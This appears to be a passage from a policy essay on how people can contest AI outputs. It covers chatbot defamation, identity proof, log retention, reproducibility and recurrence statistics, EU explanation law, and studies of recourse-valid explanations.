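Representatives can take over some of the work. A privacy group could run regular checks for people who sign up, and users could send it answers that look defamatory. noyb acted for Holmen under Article 80 after he complained to OpenAI himself and received a "template-answer". This arrangement creates a privacy risk, because the group must hold names and accusations that its members don't want spread. A group that acts without permission could do more harm. Holmen put his name to a complaint that became public, but someone else might prefer that a false murder story stay in one chat.

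Dana has no reliable way to find out what her neighbour read. The best source may be the neighbour, who has the answer and may know her well enough to doubt it. A button for reporting false claims about real people would let the company check the answer without contacting Dana, though a neighbour who believes the accusation would have no reason to use it.

### Proving whom the text describes

When Dana complains, the company needs to know that she is who she says she is and that the answer is about her. Companies such as OpenAI already check the identity of people who make privacy requests, but a passport only confirms who Dana is, not that the answer is about her.

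Holmen's case was unusually clear because the false story contained details of his real life. Suppose a chatbot says only that a woman with Dana's name stole from her employer. Sixty women in the country have that name, and another of them did steal. Blocking the sentence would suppress a true statement about that woman, but if the company does nothing, people who know Dana will go on reading that she is a thief. The credit bureau had also confused Dana with someone else, but it could compare dates of birth and addresses. A model has no such file on either woman. *What Should LLMs Forget?* explains that a model stores information implicitly across its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without direct links to the training data.

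A reviewer should therefore apply the test from defamation law, which is whether a reasonable reader would take the words to refer to the claimant, instead of asking which woman the model "meant". If the neighbour asked about the Dana who lives at number 14 and used to work at the pharmacy, the answer is about her, whichever woman's history ended up in the training data. So the reviewer has to look at the question as well as the answer. If the question contained only a common name, Dana may be unable to prove that the answer refers to her. The company could still make the chatbot point out that several people share the name, which would help all 60 women and require no identity check.

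Strict checks also intrude on privacy. To prove that she is the Dana at number 14, she might have to send the company an address and a work history that it didn't have before. Some people lack the right papers or have changed their names. The company should ask for more proof when a mistake would do more damage. It needs little proof of identity to remove an accusation that is false of everyone with that name, and much more to remove a home address or a true conviction.

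### What happened in 43 real contests

Pi and colleagues studied who contests AI in practice and how companies and governments respond. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and got 296 results. They also drew on two earlier academic studies and on news coverage. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept cases in which identifiable people took action and made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and left out manifestos and general online discussion. They stopped at 43 cases, when further ones added nothing new to their categories. Three researchers coded the cases, disagreed on 12, and resolved those disagreements by finding more evidence.

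The study sorts contesters into four kinds. Affected individuals usually act after a concrete loss. Public-interest groups support them, or act for a whole population when the harm is hard to trace to particular victims. Professional bodies, unions and employees often object before any harm has occurred. Regulators are the fourth kind, since gaps in their powers can leave them making demands that a company ignores. For example, Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has largely avoided paying its European fines.

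According to the study's case table, affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 contests but acted alone in only two. In one, Jake Moffatt won compensation from Air Canada after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a fare. In the other, a customer sued McDonald's for allegedly collecting voiceprints at a drive-through, and the case ended without a substantive result.

Companies and public authorities responded in six ways:

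- Denying responsibility. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.
- Denying or playing down the harm. An executive at NEDA, an American eating disorders charity, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot. NEDA later shut the chatbot down.
- Restricting contests. Arkansas told people whose home care it had cut that they had to exhaust its internal remedies before going to court. The state's Supreme Court disagreed.
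- Justifying the system. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called the results of a school grading algorithm "robust" in 2020, days before his government abandoned it.
- Avoiding scrutiny. Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret.
- Conceding slowly. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace that formula and still had not fully done so in 2026, some 14 years after the lawsuit began.

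Some contests won individuals money or restored their benefits, some led organisations to repair or withdraw a system, and some changed laws or company policies. Others achieved little or remain unresolved. Success of one kind did not depend on success of another. Character.AI, for example, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s before any of the families' lawsuits had ended. Thirteen contests finished in the year they began, but three of those brought at most a symbolic response.

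The study deliberately covers well-documented, high-impact cases, so it can show how contests unfold but not how often they succeed. The researchers acknowledge that public sources favour high-profile incidents over quieter ones. Someone who emailed a company, got a correction and told nobody would not appear in the sample, nor would someone who gave up. Individuals may therefore act alone much more often than two cases in 43 suggests. The sample also includes cases about data centres and military contracts, but none about a chatbot's false statement about a private person. Still, the responses are a useful warning to legislators that a company wanting to restrict contests could start by using vague rules on standing to dispute that the claimant is the person described or that a group may speak for her.

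### Who uses a right to appeal

A right that people must exercise for themselves is most useful to those with time, money and confidence. This is a serious criticism of individual rights to contest, and American health insurance provides good evidence for it.

Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. The health policy research organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. This works out at about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 successes and 3.6 million unchallenged refusals.

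Nobody knows how many of those 3.6 million refusals were wrong. People probably appeal the strongest cases, so the success rate would fall if everyone appealed. An appeal can also succeed simply because it supplies a document missing from the first request. But if even a fifth of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be over 700,000 errors, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. The share was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The 67% is not comparable with the previous year's figure because it covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests. Insurers also don't have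 to publish the number of appeals, so the new data cannot show how many people use the right to appeal.

Insurers deny poorer patients' claims more often, and these patients are less likely to contest a denial. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households earning under $30,000 a year and 1.02% from those earning $100,000 or more. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden from Health Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) reports research by health policy scholar Michal Horný finding that low-income patients and their providers were less likely to contest a denial. *Rationing by Inconvenience* found the same gap in appeals, and found that patients who underestimated the success rate of appeals were less likely to file one. A company could therefore encourage valid contests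 by publishing how many succeed.

The evidence on race is mixed. UMass Amherst reports that historically marginalised groups contested fewer denials than white patients but won more often when they did contest. *Rationing by Inconvenience*, however, found that Black Medicaid patients were less likely to win.

A patient knows about the refusal, but a person whom a chatbot describes usually receives no notice, so the share who contest will probably be far below 11.5%. Those who do contest will not be typical, which will also skew any statistics companies compile from contests.

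The criticism is right about the burden, but abolishing the right would have left the refusals of the 380,000 successful patients in place. Removing steps is better. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to do anything. KFF cites the US health department's inspector general as suggesting that this automatic review gives insurers a reason to examine appeals more closely. That may explain why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more refusals than insurers in the other two markets.

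### Contests on behalf of a group

Another way to reduce the burden is to let one contest help many people. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right to contest, and Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, called for group rights as well. A group could contest a system by showing that it discriminates against or otherwise harms a community. One representative's successful challenge could reopen the decisions about everyone in the same position. If an applicant showed that a letting agency's model marked down people on housing benefit, the agency would have to reconsider every such applicant, including those who never complained.

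Kaminski and Malgieri also suggest that the regulator require a company to reassess a system's risks and notify the regulator once enough of the affected people have contested its outputs. A very high number of contests could lead to a recall. They add that a lack of contests would not show that a system is acceptable, and the Medicare figures support this. The proposal works better for decisions than for statements. A letting agency knows how many applicants it ranked, but nobody knows how many people a chatbot has described, so 500 complaints could come from a large share of them or a tiny one.

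Current law offers only parts of this. Article 80 lets an organisation complain or sue on people's behalf but gives it no say in how a system works. The EU's Data Governance Act recognises data cooperatives, which help members exercise their rights over data and could run the name checks described earlier. In the United States, voluntary guidance from the standards agency NIST suggests letting affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that requires companies to adopt what affected groups recommend.

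*Position* (2025) proposes a collective "Right to AI", which would go further by giving the public a part in setting a system's objectives and data practices. That might prevent the stereotyped crime stories, but it would not clear Dana's name, so a collective right can add to an individual right but not replace it.

Group rights could also reproduce the inequality they are meant to correct. Diakopoulos notes that groups can often gather more resources and information than individuals, but some groups are much richer than others. Kaminski concludes in *Voices In, Voices Out* that none of the laws she examined gives affected groups adequate transparency and expertise. Without public money for testing and legal help, group contests would mostly serve people already represented by an effective organisation.

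Deciding who may speak for a group is also hard. Kaminski and Malgieri found that almost none of the laws they surveyed defines what it means to represent one. If the government defines it, the community loses some of its choice, and if the company does, it can choose someone unlikely to challenge it. Who the representative is matters less for the crime stories, because anyone can repeat the association's test and the result doesn't depend on whom the association represents. It matters much more when a representative negotiates a settlement, so the people affected should then be able to reject the terms and keep their own right to contest.

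## Proving what the model said

Unlike the missed payments in Dana's credit file, the chatbot's accusation exists only in the neighbour's chat and perhaps in the company's logs, and a reviewer who asks the same question may get a different answer. Dana therefore needs a record of the chat to prove that the model accused her, and she needs someone to test the model repeatedly to show that it is likely to accuse her again.

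### What a usable record holds

The disputed sentence alone tells a reviewer very little. A usable record contains the following items, which different people hold.

| Item | Why a reviewer needs it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and earlier conversation | To see whom the answer is about and whether the user asked for fiction | The user, and the company until it deletes the chat |
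| Full answer | To read the accusation with any caveats around it | The same |
| Model version | To test the right model | The developer |
| System instructions, the hidden text a service puts before each conversation | To see whether the service steered the answer | Whoever runs the service |
| Memories saved from the user's other chats | To see whether the user supplied the accusation earlier | The company, and partly the user |
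| Search results and the text of pages the model read | To tell a false source from an invention | The company; the user may see only links |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | To rerun the question under the same conditions | Whoever runs the service |
| Date and time | To match the chat to a version and a log entry | The user and the company |

Some models work as agents, meaning they also use tools to take actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund. Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that an agent's behaviour also depends on what its tools return. If an agent refuses a refund because the order database timed out, a record of the conversation alone would not show the cause.

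A screenshot of the neighbour's chat shows the question, the answer and possibly the date. Anyone can change the words on a web page with a browser's built-in tools before taking the screenshot. Even a genuine screenshot may leave out an earlier message in which the neighbour asked for a story about a pharmacist who steals. A log that the service writes automatically is harder to fake and includes the items that users never see. But Dana is complaining about the company that controls this log, and the company could hand over only part of it. She also can't find out what the model said by asking it, because its reply would be newly generated text.

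A screenshot should therefore be enough to open a contest, and the company should then have to check it against the log. Companies could also attach a digital signature to each conversation, a code that only the company can produce and that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. The neighbour could then prove where the text came from even if the company had deleted its copy.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

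In Hydari and Iqbal's notation, slightly simplified, a model's output is $Y = D(P(\cdot \mid S), R)$, where $S$ is everything the model receives, $P$ is the token probabilities it computes, $D$ is the procedure for drawing tokens, and $R$ is the state of the software's random number generator. If all of these stay the same, so does the output, but in practice an outsider can hold very few of them constant.

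To fix $R$, a tester must set the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In 2023 OpenAI began letting programmers choose one and described the results as "mostly deterministic". Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can still vary even when the seed and the recorded system configuration match. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, users report that the company has marked the setting as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface. Outsiders are losing control of $D$ as well. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores any temperature a programmer requests.

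Even at a temperature of zero, the probabilities themselves can shift, because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A chatbot's servers process many people's requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that longer answers vary more.

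Horace He identified batch size as the main cause in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. He and his colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, then gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but that the first version of the method cut the number of tokens the server could process by about 61.5%. A later project, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, checks it, and rolls back any text that fails the check. The extra computation depends on how much of the traffic needs to be reproducible.

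Exact reproduction is now possible, at some engineering expense. A letting agency could pay for it when ranking applicants, while ordinary chats ran faster without it. But the service would have to use the method when it first produced the ranking, because switching it on after a complaint would not recreate the original conditions.

A rerun can also fail because the company has changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which programmers use models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes, counting only those that far exceeded an endpoint's usual fluctuation. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked about some earlier suspected changes, two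 companies declined to give details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, though either can alter an answer.

A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. In one case, the provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A product name can also refer to different models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated "chat-latest", the name programmers use to access the latest ChatGPT model, on 24 November 2026 and promises regular updates. A complaint that specifies only "ChatGPT, in November" may therefore not identify the model.

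Finally, the neighbour and the reviewer may unknowingly send different text to the model. If the neighbour once told the chatbot that money had gone missing at the pharmacy, a saved memory of that remark could produce the accusation. OpenAI's temporary chats stay out of the user's history but can still draw on memories unless the user turns personalisation off. Live search has a similar effect, because a web page that confused Dana with someone else may have changed by the time the reviewer looks. The company would have to store the text the model read as well as the link.

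A failed rerun is therefore poor evidence that the neighbour invented the answer. The company can investigate what happened using the saved version, memories and search results. It should test the live service to find out whether the problem continues.

### Measuring the recurrence rate

The recurrence rate is the share of repeated runs in which a model produces the disputed statement. Suppose a privacy group asks about Dana 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and four answers call her a thief. The estimate is $4/50$, or 8%, but another 50 runs might produce two accusations or seven. A range of plausible values is more honest than a single figure. One common method, the Wilson interval, works reasonably well for small counts:

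$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.08$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from about 3% to 19%. The group can say with some confidence that the accusation appears more often than once in a thousand answers, but it cannot tell whether the rate is one in six or one in thirty.

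Rare statements take many more runs to find. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing the statement at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, $n$ must be at least $\ln(0.05)/\ln(1-p)$, which is 36 runs at a rate of 8% and 299 at a rate of 1%. A company that reruns Dana's question 20 times and sees no accusation has shown very little, because a statement with a 1% rate would not appear in 82% of such tests.

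The same calculation gives an upper limit when a test finds nothing. If 300 runs contain no accusation, the upper 95% bound on the accusation rate $p$ solves $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$, which puts it at just under 1%. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of runs. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people ask. If 30 acquaintances and employers each asked once, a 1% rate would give a 26% chance that at least one read that Dana was a thief.

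These calculations assume that all the runs are alike, but the wording of the question can matter more than chance. Suppose the group did ten runs for each of five wordings, and all four accusations came from "Why did Dana leave the pharmacy?" The rate would be 40% for that wording and zero for the others. If the company tested only "Who is Dana?", it might find no accusations even in 10,000 runs. If Dana's representative tested only "What did Dana steal?", almost every answer might accuse her, because the question implies that she stole something.

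In the 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues, sampling five prompts ten times each detected changes in a model better than sampling one prompt 50 times. Testing whether a model makes a particular statement is a different task, but the reason for varying the prompts is similar, since the statement may appear only with some wordings. A fair test should include the user's original question, with the conversation before it, and several neutral questions that an ordinary person might ask. Both sides should agree on the list before anyone sees the answers, and should also decide whether "left amid questions about missing stock" counts as an accusation. The results should show how often the statement appeared for each wording, because an average would depend on how many leading questions were on the list.

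### Letting claimants test altered inputs

Running the model repeatedly suits disputes over false statements, but a rental applicant whom a landlord's model ranked 31st needs to know why. If the landlord says the reason was her income, she may still suspect it was her surname. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes that, before any lawsuit, applicants like her should be able to change details of their applications and see whether the result changes.

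Stewart argues that most reforms address only the first of five ways in which a contest can fail:

1. The applicant doesn't know why she was refused.
2. She receives an explanation but has no evidence to check it.
3. She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
4. An appeal body exists but has no clear standard for deciding.
5. She wins and nothing changes.

The proposal targets the second failure. After an adverse decision in which software played a material part, the person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered inputs and receive scores and rankings, but no information about the model's internal workings. The company would have to test the version that made the decision and keep logs for three years. If it had not kept that version, the reviewer would presume in her favour.

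In Stewart's worked example, a 58-year-old engineer, Maria, scores 0.42 in a hiring screen with a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. This result gives Maria grounds for an appeal in which the employer must justify the difference, though it doesn't prove age discrimination. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be grounds for an appeal, even if it didn't change the outcome.

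Companies already offer something similar in counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have passed with three more years' experience". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) examines how far these explanations help people detect different kinds of error, and proposes changes to make them more useful for contests. Stewart objects that the company chooses which facts to vary, so an employer might never test whether a different graduation year would change the result.

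Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Claimants who had at least some access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those without it won one of 11. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because claimants with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and lawyers may decline cases they cannot prove, as Stewart acknowledges. The coding adds to the problem. Stewart counted claimants in borderline cases as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to do. The better argument for the proposal is that nobody should lose simply because the other side holds all the evidence.

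Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than companies may suggest. Stewart estimates that 50 queries reveal less than 1% of a typical scoring system's possible decisions. The public can often query a general-purpose model already, so the main secret is the landlord's instructions, which the test need not disclose. Other applicants' privacy is harder to protect. A ranking depends on all 40 applications, so the test has to include them. If the applicant kept raising her stated income until she overtook the person above her, she might work out roughly what that person earns. So the test should return only her own position, perhaps as a band of five places.

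Applicants might also use the tests to learn which words get better results from the model. Stewart replies that American housing groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without the widespread gaming that critics predicted. For sensitive systems such as fraud detection, Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests. Cheating by companies seems to be the greater danger, since a company could recognise the test queries and treat them more fairly than real ones, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. To prevent this, Stewart wants regulators to make unannounced checks with unusual alterations and punish any difference in treatment.

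Fifty queries are too few to test a model that samples its answers. Suppose the applicant reaches the top five in one of ten runs under her own surname and in four of ten under another. Even if the surname made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise about 30% of the time. With 100 runs for each surname, the same proportions would be convincing evidence that the surname mattered. The limit should therefore apply to the number of alterations, and the company should run each one enough times to distinguish its effect from chance.

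Dana didn't submit an application, but a similar test can help her. If a reviewer replaces her name with invented ones and the model calls those people thieves just as often, the question is prompting the accusation. In that case, blocking her name wouldn't protect anyone else.

### How long to keep the logs

The right to test the model version that produced an output is of little use if the conversation no longer exists. *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, and *API and data retention*, from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, show how much retention periods vary. An API is the interface other companies use to build a model into their own services.

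| Type of record | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API under a zero-retention agreement | None after processing |
| Claude API, most models | Conversation content not kept by default |
| Claude API, most capable models | 30 days |
| Claude conversation that safety systems flag | Up to two years |
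| Business customers' local sessions in Claude Code and Cowork | Six years, unless the customer sets another period |

The companies chose these periods for reasons that have little to do with people like Dana. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies 30-day retention because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system meant to detect such patterns without keeping business customers' conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. That protects privacy, but OpenAI could not later show a rejected applicant what its model had told the landlord. Anthropic also now allows zero retention for organisations that it expressly authorises.

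Even 30 days is too short for many contests. If a deployer in Colorado waits until the last day of its 30-day notice period, the developer's copy may be gone before the applicant can ask for it. Dana might not hear about the accusation for months, and OpenAI says it cannot restore the chat if the neighbour has deleted it.

Keeping every chat for three years would solve this problem but do too much harm. Chat logs contain medical questions, confessions and other people's secrets, and anyone who steals them or gets a court order can read them. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in *The New York Times*' copyright case, OpenAI had to explain to users why the normal deletion periods might not apply. A duty to keep every chat would also preserve many false statements about people like Dana to help the few who complain.

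Deployers that use a model to make significant decisions about people should instead have the duty to keep a full record. A letting agency already holds the applications, so keeping the prompts and rankings for three years would expose little more information. For ordinary chats, the company should preserve a copy when someone reports an answer and delete it when the contest ends. Developers should also keep old model versions, system instructions and a dated list of changes for several years, since these contain little or no information about users.

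If a company fails to keep a record that the law requires, the reviewer should accept the claimant's copy unless the company can show that it is false. This presumption should not apply when the company deleted a chat at the user's request, because applying it there would give companies a reason to ignore such requests.

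## Deciding what reasons are owed

A rental applicant who has proved that a landlord's model ranked her 31st of 40 still needs to know why before she can contest the ranking. What she can dispute depends on the kind of reason she gets.

### One ranking, three kinds of reason

Suppose the rent is €1,000 a month, and the landlord explains that the model ranked the applicant low because her income was less than three times the rent. She can now check the income figure the model used. If she earns €3,400 before tax and the model used her take-home pay of €2,600, she has found an error.

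A justification would be the landlord's rule that tenants must earn three times the rent, along with his reason for it, which is that he believes people with less fall into arrears. The applicant can then accept the income figure and challenge the rule. The rule may exclude tenants whose rent the state pays directly, or the landlord may have waived it for someone else. Diakopoulos draws a similar distinction for a refused loan. The borrower can argue that the bank has her debts wrong, or that a norm of fair lending should override the bank's policy.

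The landlord might instead offer recourse by telling her that a guarantor would have put her in the top five. This may help her get the next flat, but it assumes the ranking was correct and gives her no grounds for reversing this refusal. She could challenge only the advice, and only if she found a guarantor, applied for another of his flats and came 31st again.

A law that asks only for "an explanation" lets the landlord choose whichever of these is least useful to her.

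### What European law requires

The leading European case on reasons began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, and CK sued again.

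In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The court tied this to the right to contest, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't challenge it effectively. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be adequate, because neither is concise and intelligible, but complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

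Companies often respond to such requests by citing trade secrets or other people's privacy. When they do, they must now give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule denying access wherever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Similarly, the landlord could not refuse the rental applicant all information merely because the ranking also involves 39 other people.

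The word "actually" causes the most trouble for general-purpose models. The landlord can show what he asked the chatbot to do, but he may have no way to find out why the model ranked the 40 applications as it did. Read strictly, the judgment would leave him unable to meet his duty, which is a good reason not to let such a ranking decide. But the judgment concerned a conventional credit score, so courts may accept less from people who use language models. It also covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so a landlord who really chose for himself would owe nothing under it.

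Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of that gap by covering decisions in which a person also plays a part. It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. According to SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

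Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not a private landlord's choice of tenant. The applicant could try arguing that the ranking assessed her creditworthiness. A job applicant whom an employer ranked in the same way would have a much better case.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date (Holistic AI, *Article 113*). But the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which unlike the GDPR part is already law, postpones the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. For Annex III systems, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (EUR-Lex). A deployer can therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before that date. A claimant could reply that the legislators did not change Article 86 itself.

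Even after 2027, the high-risk rules may not cover older systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the rules will not apply to a system already on the market until someone significantly changes its design. This exemption may matter less for chatbots if regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change, because developers replace those models every few months.

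The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't explicitly set that test. A deployer could accurately list four "main elements" of a refusal without helping the applicant contest it or succeed next time.

### When fixing the stated reason changes nothing

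A family applying for American public housing has savings above the limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to bar it under the federal rules. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave this case to Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, and asked it to explain the refusal. The model's answer correctly stated that the family's net assets exceeded $100,000 and cited the right regulation, but a family that brought its savings under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

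Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. Let $x$ be the application, $D$ the rule that allows or denies it, and $\Delta$ the facts that the explanation cites, excluding any that define the request itself. Those are excluded because advice to apply for a different kind of grant doesn't help a student who wants this one. The explanation is recourse-valid if changing only the facts in $\Delta$ can reverse the decision, meaning that some application $y$ matches $x$ on every fact outside $\Delta$ and has $D(y) = \text{allow}$.

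When several grounds would each block an application on their own, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each. A single ground is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. The family's two grounds, savings and property, share no facts, so the explanation has to mention both.

To find out how often models manage this, Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules into software that gives exact decisions. Three came from American food assistance, public housing and federal student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a shared document. The tests used 420 refusals, half with one reason and half with several. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions, and another model extracted the facts that each explanation cited. In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had several reasons, an explanation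 that cited just one almost never gave recourse.

Checks of whether an explanation was correct could not detect the problem. Arunkumar measured how often each check would score a working explanation above a failing one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking that the explanation gave a true reason scored 0.93 for small open models on refusals with one reason, but 0.49 across all 20 models on refusals with several. Such a check fails in the housing case because an explanation that mentions only the savings is as correct as one that also mentions the home, although only the fuller one works.

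When Arunkumar asked language models to judge whether the reasons were correct, they made the same mistake and gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best model scored 0.97, but the weakest scored only 0.67. A regulator who samples refusal letters should therefore ask whether acting on their explanations would help.

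When a refusal had several reasons, five frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models of 8 to 21 billion parameters. The frontier models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had much room to improve.

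These figures make the models look somewhat better than they are, because an explanation can pass without telling the person what to change the facts to. Arunkumar also had 13 models, two of them frontier models, write to the applicant directly, and then applied exactly the changes they suggested. This reversed the decision for 8% to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% were recourse-valid.

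For some people, no advice would have worked. In the three benefit systems, facts that the applicant cannot change, such as citizenship, ruled out any recourse in 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons. Those are shares of all possible combinations of facts, so they don't show how common the problem is among real applicants. But a refusal letter should tell such a person that nothing they can change will help, because their only option is to contest the decision.

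Arunkumar's results also count against short lists of reasons. Official guidance on American credit notices advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A bank that follows it could leave out a fifth reason that would block the next application too. The bank should at least tell the applicant that other reasons exist.

The study covers refusals under fixed rules, for which software can work out exactly what would change the outcome. It doesn't cover free text, and a chatbot's ranking of tenants has no such rule behind it. But when Arunkumar withheld the rules from the strongest open model, its success rate fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% in the housing cases. A model asked to explain a decision without knowing the criteria tends to leave something out, and a landlord who never wrote his criteria down would still be asking the model for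 that kind of explanation.

A reviewer could adapt the idea by changing the facts that the landlord cites, rerunning the ranking many times and reporting how often the applicant reaches the top five. If she rarely does, the landlord's explanation is incomplete.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Recourse helps people who accept a refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what would help people who think the refusal is wrong, and concludes that the usual methods of explaining models give them little help.

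They examine three of these methods. A counterfactual explanation finds a similar profile that would have had the opposite result. LIME fits a simple linear formula around one case to show which facts pushed the score up or down. Anchors looks for conditions under which the result almost always stays the same. Any of them can reveal something that goes against common sense. For instance, LIME might show that asking for a larger loan improved a borrower's chances.

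Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a clash shows, at most, that the model is wrong about somebody similar to the borrower. Its decision in her own case may still be right, and nearly every model is wrong somewhere. Common sense can also mislead. For example, a lender has a good reason to refuse a 17-year-old and accept an almost identical 18-year-old.

They then look for evidence that should make a lender reverse a refusal by the lender's own standards. The lender approves a loan when $\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$, where $\tilde x$ is the information on file, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate that the borrower will repay, and $\tau$ is the threshold the lender has chosen. This can go wrong in three ways:

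- The file is wrong. Dana's missed payments belonged to another woman. If the correct facts would put her above the threshold, the refusal should fall.
- The model is arbitrary. Developers could usually have trained many other models that fit the data equally well, and some of them might have approved her. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.
- The file leaves out something important. A student accused of cheating may have drafts that show how she wrote the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence.

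We can use predictive multiplicity to quantify the doubt. Suppose a lender trains 20 equally good models, of which 12 would refuse a borrower and eight would approve her. Only one answer can be right given the facts on file, so at least eight of the models, or 40%, are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one language model. If the rental applicant reaches the top five in 40 runs out of 100, at least 40 of the 100 runs misplaced her, whether or not she belongs in the top five. She can't show that the landlord's run was one of them. But he can hardly claim that a single run settled the question, and he should read her application himself.

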